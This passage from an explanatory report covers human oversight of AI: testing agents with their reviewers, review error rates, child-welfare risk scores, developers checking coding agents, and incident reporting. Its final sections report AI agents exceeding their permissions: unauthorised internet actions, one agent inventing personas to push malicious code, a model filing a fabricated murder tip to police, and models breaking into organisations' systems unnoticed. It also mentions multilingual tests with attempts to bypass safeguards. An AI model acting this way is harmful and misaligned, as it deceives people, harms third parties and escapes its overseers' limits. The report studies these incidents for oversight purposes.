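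### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

If the prompt can change which cases people review, it makes sense to test the agent and the review rule as one system. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, propose a procedure for this. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

An organisation first defines what counts as success in its own workflow, how reliable the work must be and which oversight rules it would consider. One such rule might send a case to a clinician whenever the agent's stated confidence falls below a certain level. The procedure then has three steps:

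1. Run the agent on a representative sample of cases and record its results, its costs and any signals, such as confidence, that could trigger a review.
2. Use some of the cases to find the cheapest oversight rule that meets the reliability target.
3. Freeze that rule and test it on held-out cases, which played no part in choosing it.

The second step is a constrained optimisation:

minimise C(π) subject to R(π) ≥ Y

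Here π is an oversight rule and C(π) is its average cost per case, including people's time. R(π) is the share of cases that the agent and the reviewers together complete successfully, and Y is the target for that share. An organisation can also add a limit on severe failures. If no rule meets the target, the agent doesn't qualify. The third step is needed because someone who tries a hundred confidence thresholds on the same cases will probably find one that, by chance, looks better than it is.

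Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audit cases, in which the agent answers a question about a past patient's care. In one scenario, it must decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and cite the evidence in the record. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Over 1,000 audits, that is a difference of 96 reviews between two agents that would score almost the same on a leaderboard. Presumably Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

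The review figures depend on what the calculation assumes about reviewers. If reviewers corrected every mistake they received, sending them about 12% of cases at random would raise GPT-5.4 from 72.8% to 76% overall. The 39.2% figure must come from a stricter calculation, such as one that allows for reviewers' mistakes or counts only the cases the agent completes alone. A hospital needs to know which calculation was used before it budgets for clinicians' time, and it has to measure how well its own reviewers perform. Few hospitals would accept 76% as a target for important work.

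Organisations can share READY's software and its three steps, but each has to supply its own cases, definition of success, target and cost of a reviewer's hour, because the result holds only for the kind of cases in the sample. The procedure is easiest to apply when people review finished work, since researchers can then try different rules on saved results. If people step in halfway through a task, the agent's later actions change, so somebody has to run or simulate the task again for each rule.

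### Tests that several governments ran together

Governments have also checked whether a test gives the same result when different teams run it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, held its first joint exercise in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages and whether it stuck to the facts in a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

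A second exercise, led by Singapore in 2025, tested two models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy and crime, along with attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes safeguards that held up better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others.

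People and another AI model both graded the answers, and the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others. A low score in Telugu could therefore mean either that the safeguards were weaker in Telugu or that the judge misread the answers. The report recommends translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the instructions given to AI judges and clearer guidelines for human graders. A country that reuses the prompts also needs suitable translations and reliable grading in its own languages.

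A third exercise covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The participants focused on problems of method rather than on comparing models, which was sensible because the earlier results had depended so much on method.

### What to test centrally and what to test locally

The case for shared central testing rests on cost, expertise and access. Experts spent five months building the AI Security Institute's test network, while GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through it cost about $50 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). When a test is expensive to build and cheap to repeat, having every organisation build its own is wasteful. Few organisations could have done so anyway, since the institute consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority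 on cyber security, when developing its recent networks. A developer may also let a government institute test a model with its safeguards off, but giving every customer the same access would be reckless.

Central testers don't have each customer's prompts, records or staff, however. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), an article by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre about trying advanced models in the government's own cyber defence, acknowledges a related limit on what officials can learn from tests in synthetic environments. The AI Security Institute had already measured rapid progress, but the government still had to find out how the models would perform in its own defensive work.

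Task-specific tests can be fairly modest. A council that wants to sort letters could have two staff members label 200 old ones, then run its chosen system on them. If the system sorts 90% correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 94%, which is precise enough for many decisions about routine post. Most of the cost is staff time for labelling, and the council can reuse the labelled letters whenever it changes the prompt or the supplier changes the model.

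Central testing is therefore better for establishing what a model can do, including what harm it could cause, while local testing is better for establishing whether a configured system is reliable enough for its job. Central testers could make local testing easier by publishing their harness, settings and grading instructions along with the scores. An organisation could then see how its setup differs from the one tested and focus its own testing on those differences.

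## Human review of AI outputs in different workflows

An organisation that tests an AI system together with the people who review its outputs, as Chatrath and colleagues propose, needs to know how many mistakes those reviewers catch. This number depends on how the organisation arranges the work as well as on who does it.

### How a review works

Some organisations have a person review every output, while others send reviewers only those that the system flags or scores with low confidence. Under the second approach, reviewers can't correct mistakes in the outputs they aren't sent. In Yorke's simulation, changing the prompt was enough to keep nearly all the disputed labels from reviewers.

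The information available to reviewers also limits which errors they can catch. For example, a caseworker who has listened to the phone call about a case may notice that the records behind a risk score are out of date. The order in which reviewers see information matters too, because someone who forms a view before seeing the score can compare the two.

Reviewers need enough time to read the case and enough authority to disagree with the system. If an official needs a supervisor's signature to reject the system's advice but not to accept it, accepting is less work. Some agencies may take no further action after a reviewer overrides the system. An agency that reports overrides to whoever maintains the system can find a fault from a run of similar cases, even if no single reviewer recognised it.

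### When review adds mistakes

A simple formula gives the error rate after review:

final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. The first term is the rate of AI errors that remain after review, and the second is the rate of errors that reviewers introduce.

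Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases. Reviewers who correct 60% of its errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs reduce the error rate to 5.8%:

0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.040 + 0.018 = 0.058

If an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, reviewers who correct 60% of the errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs fix 60 mistakes and add 18, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5.8%. If they correct only 20% of the errors and wrongly change 5% of the correct outputs, they fix 20 mistakes and add 45, raising the error rate to 12.5%, which is worse than having no review.

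Review reduces errors only if ec > (1 − e)w, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and w is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. This condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and the AI's error rate is 10%, they can wrongly change up to 6.7% of correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. If the AI's error rate is 2%, the limit falls to 1.2%. The reviewers who cut the error rate from 10% to 5.8% would raise it from 2% to about 2.8% if their catch rate and rate of wrong changes stayed the same. An agency that replaces its model therefore has to measure the effect of review again, even if the staff and rules stay the same.

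The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, though they are seldom equally serious. An agency might accept ten needless checks to prevent one wrongly stopped benefit. Calculating e, c and w also requires knowing the right answer, and in work such as child protection people may not agree on one.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws call for human review without any measurement of this kind. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, as the EU's data protection law does. Another 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

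An agency can easily satisfy restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who clicks "approve". Rules about discretion protect people only if staff use that discretion well. None of the seven texts that call for meaningful input defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

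Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. In Green's view, American judges have often made the opposite mistake by overriding recommendations to release defendants and keeping them in jail. In terms of the formula, the police had a low c and the judges a high w. Green also argues that requiring human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets suppliers and managers shift the blame to the employee who approved its output.

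Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned form of human review works, and to get public approval before starting. Agencies could still use human review, but could no longer rely on a form of it that nobody had tested. Green's critique applies most strongly to policies that require human review without specifying anything further, and less strongly to reviews with a measured record. Green acknowledges one field study, from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

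A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, which further supports the sceptics. The experiments used older systems, so the average is not an estimate for current ones, but the comparison with the better of the two suggests that better models don't remove the problem.

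Requiring a person and an AI together to outperform either one alone is also a demanding standard. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from two more modest aims: detecting errors and taking over when the system fails. A radiologist who slightly lowers a tool's average accuracy may still be worth having if the tool sometimes breaks down. A hospital should decide which of these aims it has, because a radiologist needs different skills to run the department without the tool than to spot a doubtful result.

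Average catch rates can also hide unequal treatment. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used survey experiments in the Netherlands to look for two biases. One was automation bias, which is undue deference to a machine. The other was selective adherence, a tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, such as a prediction that a member of an ethnic minority is high-risk.

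In the first experiment, 605 citizens received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 citizens, gave the same result, but participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. In a third experiment, 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow advice when it came from an algorithm or when it matched a stereotype.

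Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the last result to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which broke while they were preparing that experiment. The tax authorities had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk, and the researchers think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the participants had also changed, and civil servants may handle such cases differently from other citizens. The experiments show that people did not defer more to algorithms than to human experts, but they don't show whether people catch an algorithm's mistakes.

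### Child-welfare screening in three counties

Field studies of child protection show what staff do with real cases. In the United States, local agencies receive reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, or "screen in". Some use a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on official records about the family. Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016, and several other places have since followed with similar tools, including Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado (Allegheny County, 2024).

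*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies decisions in Allegheny before and after the county introduced the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of staff meetings in Douglas County, one of the Colorado adopters. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses records from an unnamed large county in the western United States.

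| | Allegheny | Douglas | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 11,802 referrals, 2015–2017 | 207 referrals in 41 meetings | About 130,000 child-referral records, 2020–2023 |
| Comparison | Before and after launch, and correct against faulty scores | Discussion before and after staff saw the score | Morning teams with the score, afternoon teams without |
| Who decides | A call worker | A team | A supervisor and up to three caseworkers |
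| When staff see the score | Before deciding | After an initial decision | During the meeting, if the supervisor consults it |
| Extra step to reject a high score | A supervisor's approval | None | None |

#### Faulty scores in Allegheny

The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score is 18 or more, a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the report. For some time after launch, a fault caused the software to read certain facts about families as zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. The county disclosed the fault, so De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how staff responded to mistakes that researchers could not ethically have introduced themselves.

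Staff did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different kinds of reports. They investigated 58% of reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more before the tool was introduced, and 71% afterwards.

They sometimes overrode it, however, choosing not to investigate 34% of the reports that the screen marked as 18 or more, and 43% of those that the fault had put there by mistake. The overall figure of 34% is consistent with a later analysis by a Carnegie Mellon team, reported by the Associated Press, in which social workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time.

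Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families whose scores were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others. Allegheny County says investigators never see the score, so their decisions are a partly independent check on the call workers' judgement.

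This is encouraging evidence about one kind of mistake, in which a fault affected the score but call workers could still see the correct records and hear what the caller said. They would be less likely to catch an error in the records. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer staff would do as well. Even these experienced workers sent more than half of the mistakenly flagged reports for investigation, though some of those may have deserved it for reasons the score did not cover.

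The display may also have affected the result, because it showed a score without the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing those facts might have helped staff find the fault, but might also have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the original records.

#### Late scores in Douglas County

Douglas County adopted its tool after researchers applied it to past reports. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020), which developed the tool, staff had dropped a large share of the reports about children it scored highest and investigated a large share of the reports about children it scored lowest.

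The county added the score to an existing routine. A team reviewed the family's history, read the report, discussed it and reached an initial decision before looking at the score. The whole process took an average of about 12 minutes per report. In a randomised trial, the county gave only some teams access to the scores.

In the recorded meetings, Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. One team had meant to drop a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. Another saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and contacted colleagues already dealing with the family. Only some of the 207 reports went to teams with access to the scores, so the two changes are a larger share of the possible cases than two in 207.

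Staff welcomed scores that agreed with them and explained away those that did not. They found the middle of the scale useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Some of their objections were sound. The tool used only past records, so it could not account for an injury described in the new report. Other objections rested on guesswork. For example, staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

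The transcripts don't show whether staff were right to keep to their decisions. A team that ignores the score avoids the tool's mistakes but also loses the benefit of any correct warnings. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. A score ten points higher could go with odds of investigation from about 60% lower to 80% higher. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the county's full trial, staff with access to the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports.

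#### Fading effects in the western county

The western county introduced its tool in December 2021. Its case-management software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams had an hour for up to four reports, and the county encouraged but did not require supervisors to consult the score.

Haim and Vaithianathan report that teams with the tool investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the cases they did take on to a less intrusive family assessment. The effects were small and faded after the early months, even though supervisors consulted the score more often over time. Staff may have learned from the tool, they may have opened the score and disregarded it, or the tool may have become less accurate. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

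Even the fading of the effects is uncertain. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but its limitations section says unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, with the same average risk score. This gap is the opposite of the reported effect, and without reliable earlier data it is impossible to tell whether morning teams had always screened in a larger share. The paper's tables also pool the whole period, so they don't show how much the effects faded.

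Vaithianathan helped build Allegheny's tool, according to a disclosure by Rittenhouse, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and so has a professional interest in such tools. That makes a report of small and fading effects somewhat more credible than a report of large ones would have been.

### What differences in workflow can explain

The score seems to have influenced decisions most in Allegheny, where staff saw it before deciding and needed approval to reject a high one. In Douglas County, staff had already made up their minds when they saw the score and could ignore it without consequences. These arrangements plausibly explain the difference.

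The studies cannot prove that workflow caused the differences in results, because the counties also differ in their staff, families, tools and dates, and the researchers measured different things. Douglas County and the western county are more alike. Both use team meetings without a rule on high scores, and both tools apply the same statistical method to 460 facts about a family to predict whether a child will be removed within two years. Both studies found small effects, which could be due to the meetings or to the shared design of the tools. Douglas County's trial randomised access to the score, so it can show what the score added to the team meetings but not what would have happened if teams had seen it earlier. A county could test the effect of workflow by randomly varying when teams see the score, or by requiring a supervisor's signature in only some weeks.

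Differences in workflow also cannot settle how much influence a score should have. Allegheny's approval rule gives a flag extra weight whether the flag is correct or mistaken. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that counties might investigate high-scoring reports unless the team records a reason not to. They found that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the law requires staff to consider the new allegation, which the score leaves out, so a team may have good reason to reject even an accurate prediction.

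Evidence from elsewhere suggests that such tools can help, though usually only modestly. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that using the tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a randomised trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills in which a tool led to fewer injuries recorded by hospitals. That result is stronger than any from the three county studies because it concerns harm to children and not just agreement with a score. A county that wanted the same benefit would have to copy the routine around the tool, or at least find out which parts of that routine mattered.

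### Developers who oversee software agents

A child-welfare worker reviews one score at a time, while a developer who uses a software agent has to judge a long series of actions and sometimes thousands of lines of code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers about how they do this. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers.

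The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could delete, wrote standing instructions and agreed a plan with it. They also divided large jobs into small ones they could test separately. Few watched the agent while it worked. They did most of their checking at the end, when they had to review a large amount of code that they had not written and did not know well. If they asked for a correction, they had to check everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

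Developers used shortcuts to cope with the volume. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results instead of reading the code, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers working in an unfamiliar programming language tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work. One had released a feature in a language they had not known a month earlier.

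Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts because a team can run them again after every change. But they catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for, and an agent may have written the tests itself. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their outputs agreed. Comparing outputs can catch a mistake that only one agent makes, but not one that both make.

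Developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One who worked on part of a larger system read every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. This seems sensible, but it means a company's rule that "a developer reviews all code" can involve very different amounts of work.

The study describes practices but doesn't measure how many errors each one caught. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, mostly with experienced developers at well-funded firms who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is why their participants could manage without live monitoring. An organisation that gives an agent a longer task can't assume checking the result at the end will be enough, especially if the agent can do damage before it finishes.

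### When there are too few reviewers

Some organisations don't have enough people for the review they have promised. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left the agency without the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

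Rojas, speaking as one official, would give agents minimal privileges and let them run without a person only where the agency had a strong risk-management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a protected zone within them. The agency would still monitor the networks and tools continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a gun to a child.

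Limiting an agent's privileges can stop it from deleting a database, and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used similar restrictions. Such limits do much less to prevent wrong answers. An agent allowed only to draft letters can still wrongly tell a farmer that he or she doesn't qualify for a loan. Network monitoring won't catch that mistake, because nothing unusual has happened on the network.

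Rojas's complaint is still a fair objection to rules that assume unlimited reviewers. Allegheny County makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. If it discussed each one for 12 minutes, as Douglas County's teams do, it would need about 16 hours of meetings a day, each with several people. A county that copied Douglas County's routine without enough staff would have to shorten the discussions in which the team forms its own view.

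An agency with few reviewers could check a random sample of outputs to estimate the AI's error rate and notice when it rises. But if staff review 10% of outputs at random, they can correct only about 10% of the mistakes, however good they are. To prevent individual mistakes, the agency has to direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong or most harmful if they are, and leave some tasks to people if it can't review the AI's work on them properly.

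### What another organisation can copy

Four requirements apply wherever an organisation relies on people to catch an AI's mistakes. Reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, enough time to examine the case, and the competence and information to recognise an error. The organisation also has to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed review can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Staff training records, such as those in the US agencies' inventory, are at best evidence of competence and do not show whether the other three requirements are met.

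The arrangements that meet these requirements differ between organisations. Requiring a supervisor's signature to override the AI may make staff more careful in one office and discourage justified overrides in another. Team discussion suits a county with enough caseworkers, while a software company may get more from good tests. Each organisation also has to decide how many cases a reviewer can handle, which cases to send for review and whether reviewers see the AI's answer before forming their own. An organisation can reasonably start by copying another's choices, provided that somebody checks the results.

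An organisation can measure how well reviewers catch AI mistakes by adding cases with known answers, some correct and some wrong, to their normal work. The mistakes should resemble real ones, and reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are tests. With fifty planted mistakes, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful review from a nominal one.

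Measuring how often reviewers change correct outputs to wrong ones takes far more cases. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of fifty correct outputs would contain one such change on average, and quite possibly none. With 500, the agency could estimate the rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. It needs that precision when the AI is accurate, because a difference of one or two points then determines whether the review helps. Where no one can be sure of the right answer, as in child protection, a second team could judge a sample of cases without seeing the score or the first team's decision. Disagreements would show supervisors which decisions to examine, though not which team was right.

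## Reporting AI incidents across organisations

Even careful reviewers at an agency will miss some of the AI's mistakes. Other organisations that use the same model may be vulnerable to the same mistakes, and incident reporting gives them a chance to learn about a failure before it happens to them.

### Six steps from a failure to a fix

A report is one step in a longer chain. Suppose a hospital uses software that writes up what doctors dictate:

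1. Something goes wrong. The doctor says "fifteen milligrams" and the software writes "fifty".
2. Someone notices. A pharmacist thinks the dose looks too high and phones the doctor.
3. Someone decides that it counts. If the pharmacist puts the error down to the doctor's typing, nobody will look at the software.
4. Someone reports it. The pharmacist fills in a form and sends it to the hospital's safety team.
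5. Someone analyses it. The team plays back the recording, finds the cause and looks for the same error in other notes.
6. Others act on it. The supplier corrects the software, and other hospitals check their own notes.

If any step fails, the later ones don't happen. A second hospital can copy the form in an afternoon, but the form mostly helps with the fourth step. The hospital also needs pharmacists with time to question a dose and a safety team that can get hold of the recording.

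Hospital forms typically ask for basic clinical details and a brief description, and some hospitals add a list of incidents that staff should always report (Vincent, 2007, *Incident reporting and patient safety*). Such a list is worth copying because it leaves less to individual judgement at the third step.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

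The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses the next year. But pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf since 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of an event in their own words. At least two analysts with aviation experience read the report, and they may phone the sender for more detail. NASA then date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the sender's name and posts it back, keeping no copy. If the analysts spot an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. NASA also publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons and a public database without names.

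The FAA encourages reporting by normally waiving the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported the event to NASA within ten days. The stamped strip that NASA returns is proof of the report. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people who have broken the rules in the previous five years.

NASA can't order anyone to act on its aviation safety alerts. The alerts work because airlines, manufacturers and regulators have staff whose job is to investigate hazards and remove them. In Cartwright's terms, these staff are a support factor. They are easy to overlook when copying the reporting system because they work outside it.

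### What health care left behind

A government report in 2000 urged England's health service to learn from its failures as airlines did. In 2003, the National Patient Safety Agency launched the National Reporting and Learning System for England and Wales. Staff reported incidents to their own hospital or clinic, which passed the reports to the central database.

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2015), Carl Macrae, a psychologist then at Oxford, argues that health care copied aviation's incident database but missed most of what made it useful. He contrasts two images from the early patient-safety movement. The first is a defective orange wire found in one aircraft, which leads to prompt checks of aircraft of that type across the industry. The second is the row of 47 four-drawer filing cabinets that British Airways had in 1989, full of past investigations that would have taken a huge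 staff to search for trends. Macrae thinks hospitals hoped that incident reports would lead to prompt, widespread action, but instead built up collections of reports that were hard to learn from.

When health care adopted incident reporting from aviation, the main thing it left out was investigation. Airlines had investigated serious accidents for decades before they began to collect reports of smaller events, and health care had no comparable experience. In aviation, a report is a brief and often inaccurate prompt for somebody to investigate. If a patient receives another patient's medicine, that fact alone justifies an investigation, and a longer form would only gather details that may turn out to be wrong. Health services instead tried to improve their forms and categories, but better data cannot replace an investigation on the ward.

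Hospitals also asked staff to report too much. The English definition covered any unintended or unexpected incident that led to harm or could have, and managers took a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports that Macrae cites, or roughly 340,000. Airline investigators worry about over-reporting because routine reports take their time away from events that nobody expected. A hospital could count ordinary falls in some other way and free its investigators for those events.

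Many hospitals also changed who received the reports. At airlines, reports typically go to an independent safety team that answers to the board. These hospitals had staff report to their own managers, who could discipline them or keep bad news from going any higher. Staff often heard nothing back, which gave them little reason to report again.

Macrae writes that "we collect too much and do too little". The article is an expert's argument and doesn't measure whether hospitals that investigate more have fewer accidents. It also slightly overstates the problem with collecting many reports. NASA has received more than two million, far too many to investigate each in depth, so it has experienced people sort them. The number of reports matters less than how many people are free to read and follow up on them.

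Health-care reporting did produce useful warnings. Macrae cites a 2008 National Patient Safety Agency notice about hydrogen peroxide in the water supplied to dialysis machines as an example of good learning. Hospitals can use the chemical to disinfect their pipes, and dialysis exposes a patient's blood to large amounts of water across a thin membrane. Staff on a kidney ward may not know what the engineers have put in the pipes, so they can learn from an outside warning about a risk they would struggle to identify themselves.

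Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015) defended the database itself in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practices and similar services and developed a method for drawing lessons from them. They agreed with Macrae that simply collecting more reports was the wrong aim. In his *Author response* (2015), Macrae accepted that such analysis can find the causes of common events and help to set priorities, but maintained that in many places collecting data still drew attention away from making improvements.

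The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. A central database can show a pattern that no single clinic would see, but somebody in each clinic still has to change what people do. A country that copies the database without paying for this local work should expect some good alerts but little change in its clinics.

Every aircraft of one type has the same wiring, so an alert can list exactly which ones to check. But two organisations with the same language model may set it up differently, and so see different mistakes. An AI alert therefore has to describe the setup as well as the model, or its readers can't tell whether it concerns them.

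### Why report counts can't be compared

It is tempting to use the number of reports as a measure of safety, and the chain shows why this goes wrong. The number of reports an organisation receives is roughly:

reports = uses × incident rate × chance of notice × chance of report

The incident rate is the share of uses in which something goes wrong. The chance of notice is the share of those incidents that somebody spots, and the chance of report is the share of spotted incidents that somebody writes up. Here are two agencies that each use an AI system 10,000 times:

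| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Incident rate | 1% | 3% |
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of notice | 80% | 20% |
| Incidents noticed | 80 | 60 |
| Chance of report | 75% | 50% |
| Reports | 60 | 30 |

Agency B has half as many reports as Agency A but three times as many incidents. Dividing reports by uses doesn't correct this mismatch, since both agencies have the same number of uses.

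Trends within one agency can also mislead. Suppose Agency B halves its incident rate to 1.5% and trains its staff to notice 60% of incidents. It will now receive 45 reports (10,000 × 0.015 × 0.60 × 0.50), 50% more than before, even though it has half as many incidents. A minister who rewarded agencies for falling report numbers would penalise Agency B for improving. Conversely, Macrae points out that a fall in hospital reports may mean only that staff have got used to a problem or grown tired of reporting it.

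Serious incidents are easier to compare because people rarely overlook a death, though they may overlook the software's part in it. For other incidents, agencies need a second source of data. Each agency could check a random sample of 1,000 uses in detail, whether or not anyone had complained. Agency A would find about 10 incidents and Agency B about 30, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The sample would also show what share of incidents produced a report, and so where reporting is failing.

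Testing laboratories can come closer to a true rate, because they record every run. The UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, Digital Trends reported. In the most serious case an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But one run may contain several actions, so the share of runs that went wrong may be lower than 16%. Comparing the two models would also require knowing how many runs each one had.

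### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a tip about an unsolved murder from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, through a website they run for such cases. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and included a made-up account of seeing someone nearby who matched the description.

Anthropic had instructed Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms.

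The police marked the tip as spam, which they have not explained, and never passed it to homicide detectives. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. A rule requiring Anthropic to report immediately could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. To avoid the rest, the company would have had to search its records sooner.

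#### What each side could see

Only Anthropic could recognise this as an AI incident, because it had the transcript of what the model read and did. The police had a short message that looked like any other useless tip. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. The spam label protected the detectives, but it also made people less likely to look at the message again and wonder who had sent it.

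Only the police, however, could say what effect the tip had. Even if a detective had spent a day looking for the witness, Anthropic's transcript would have shown the same form and click. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases found so far as having "minimal real-world impact". The police records support that description for the Philadelphia case. In general, though, a provider can't judge the impact of its model's actions without asking the people affected.

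When a model breaks into a computer system, the owner has its own logs and a reason to watch them, but can still miss the intrusion. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, two of the organisations "didn't even notice".

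#### How Anthropic searched

Providers can miss incidents too, even with complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found those three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan missed some transcripts it should have included. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in from January.

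Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the original scan, though it relies on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others.

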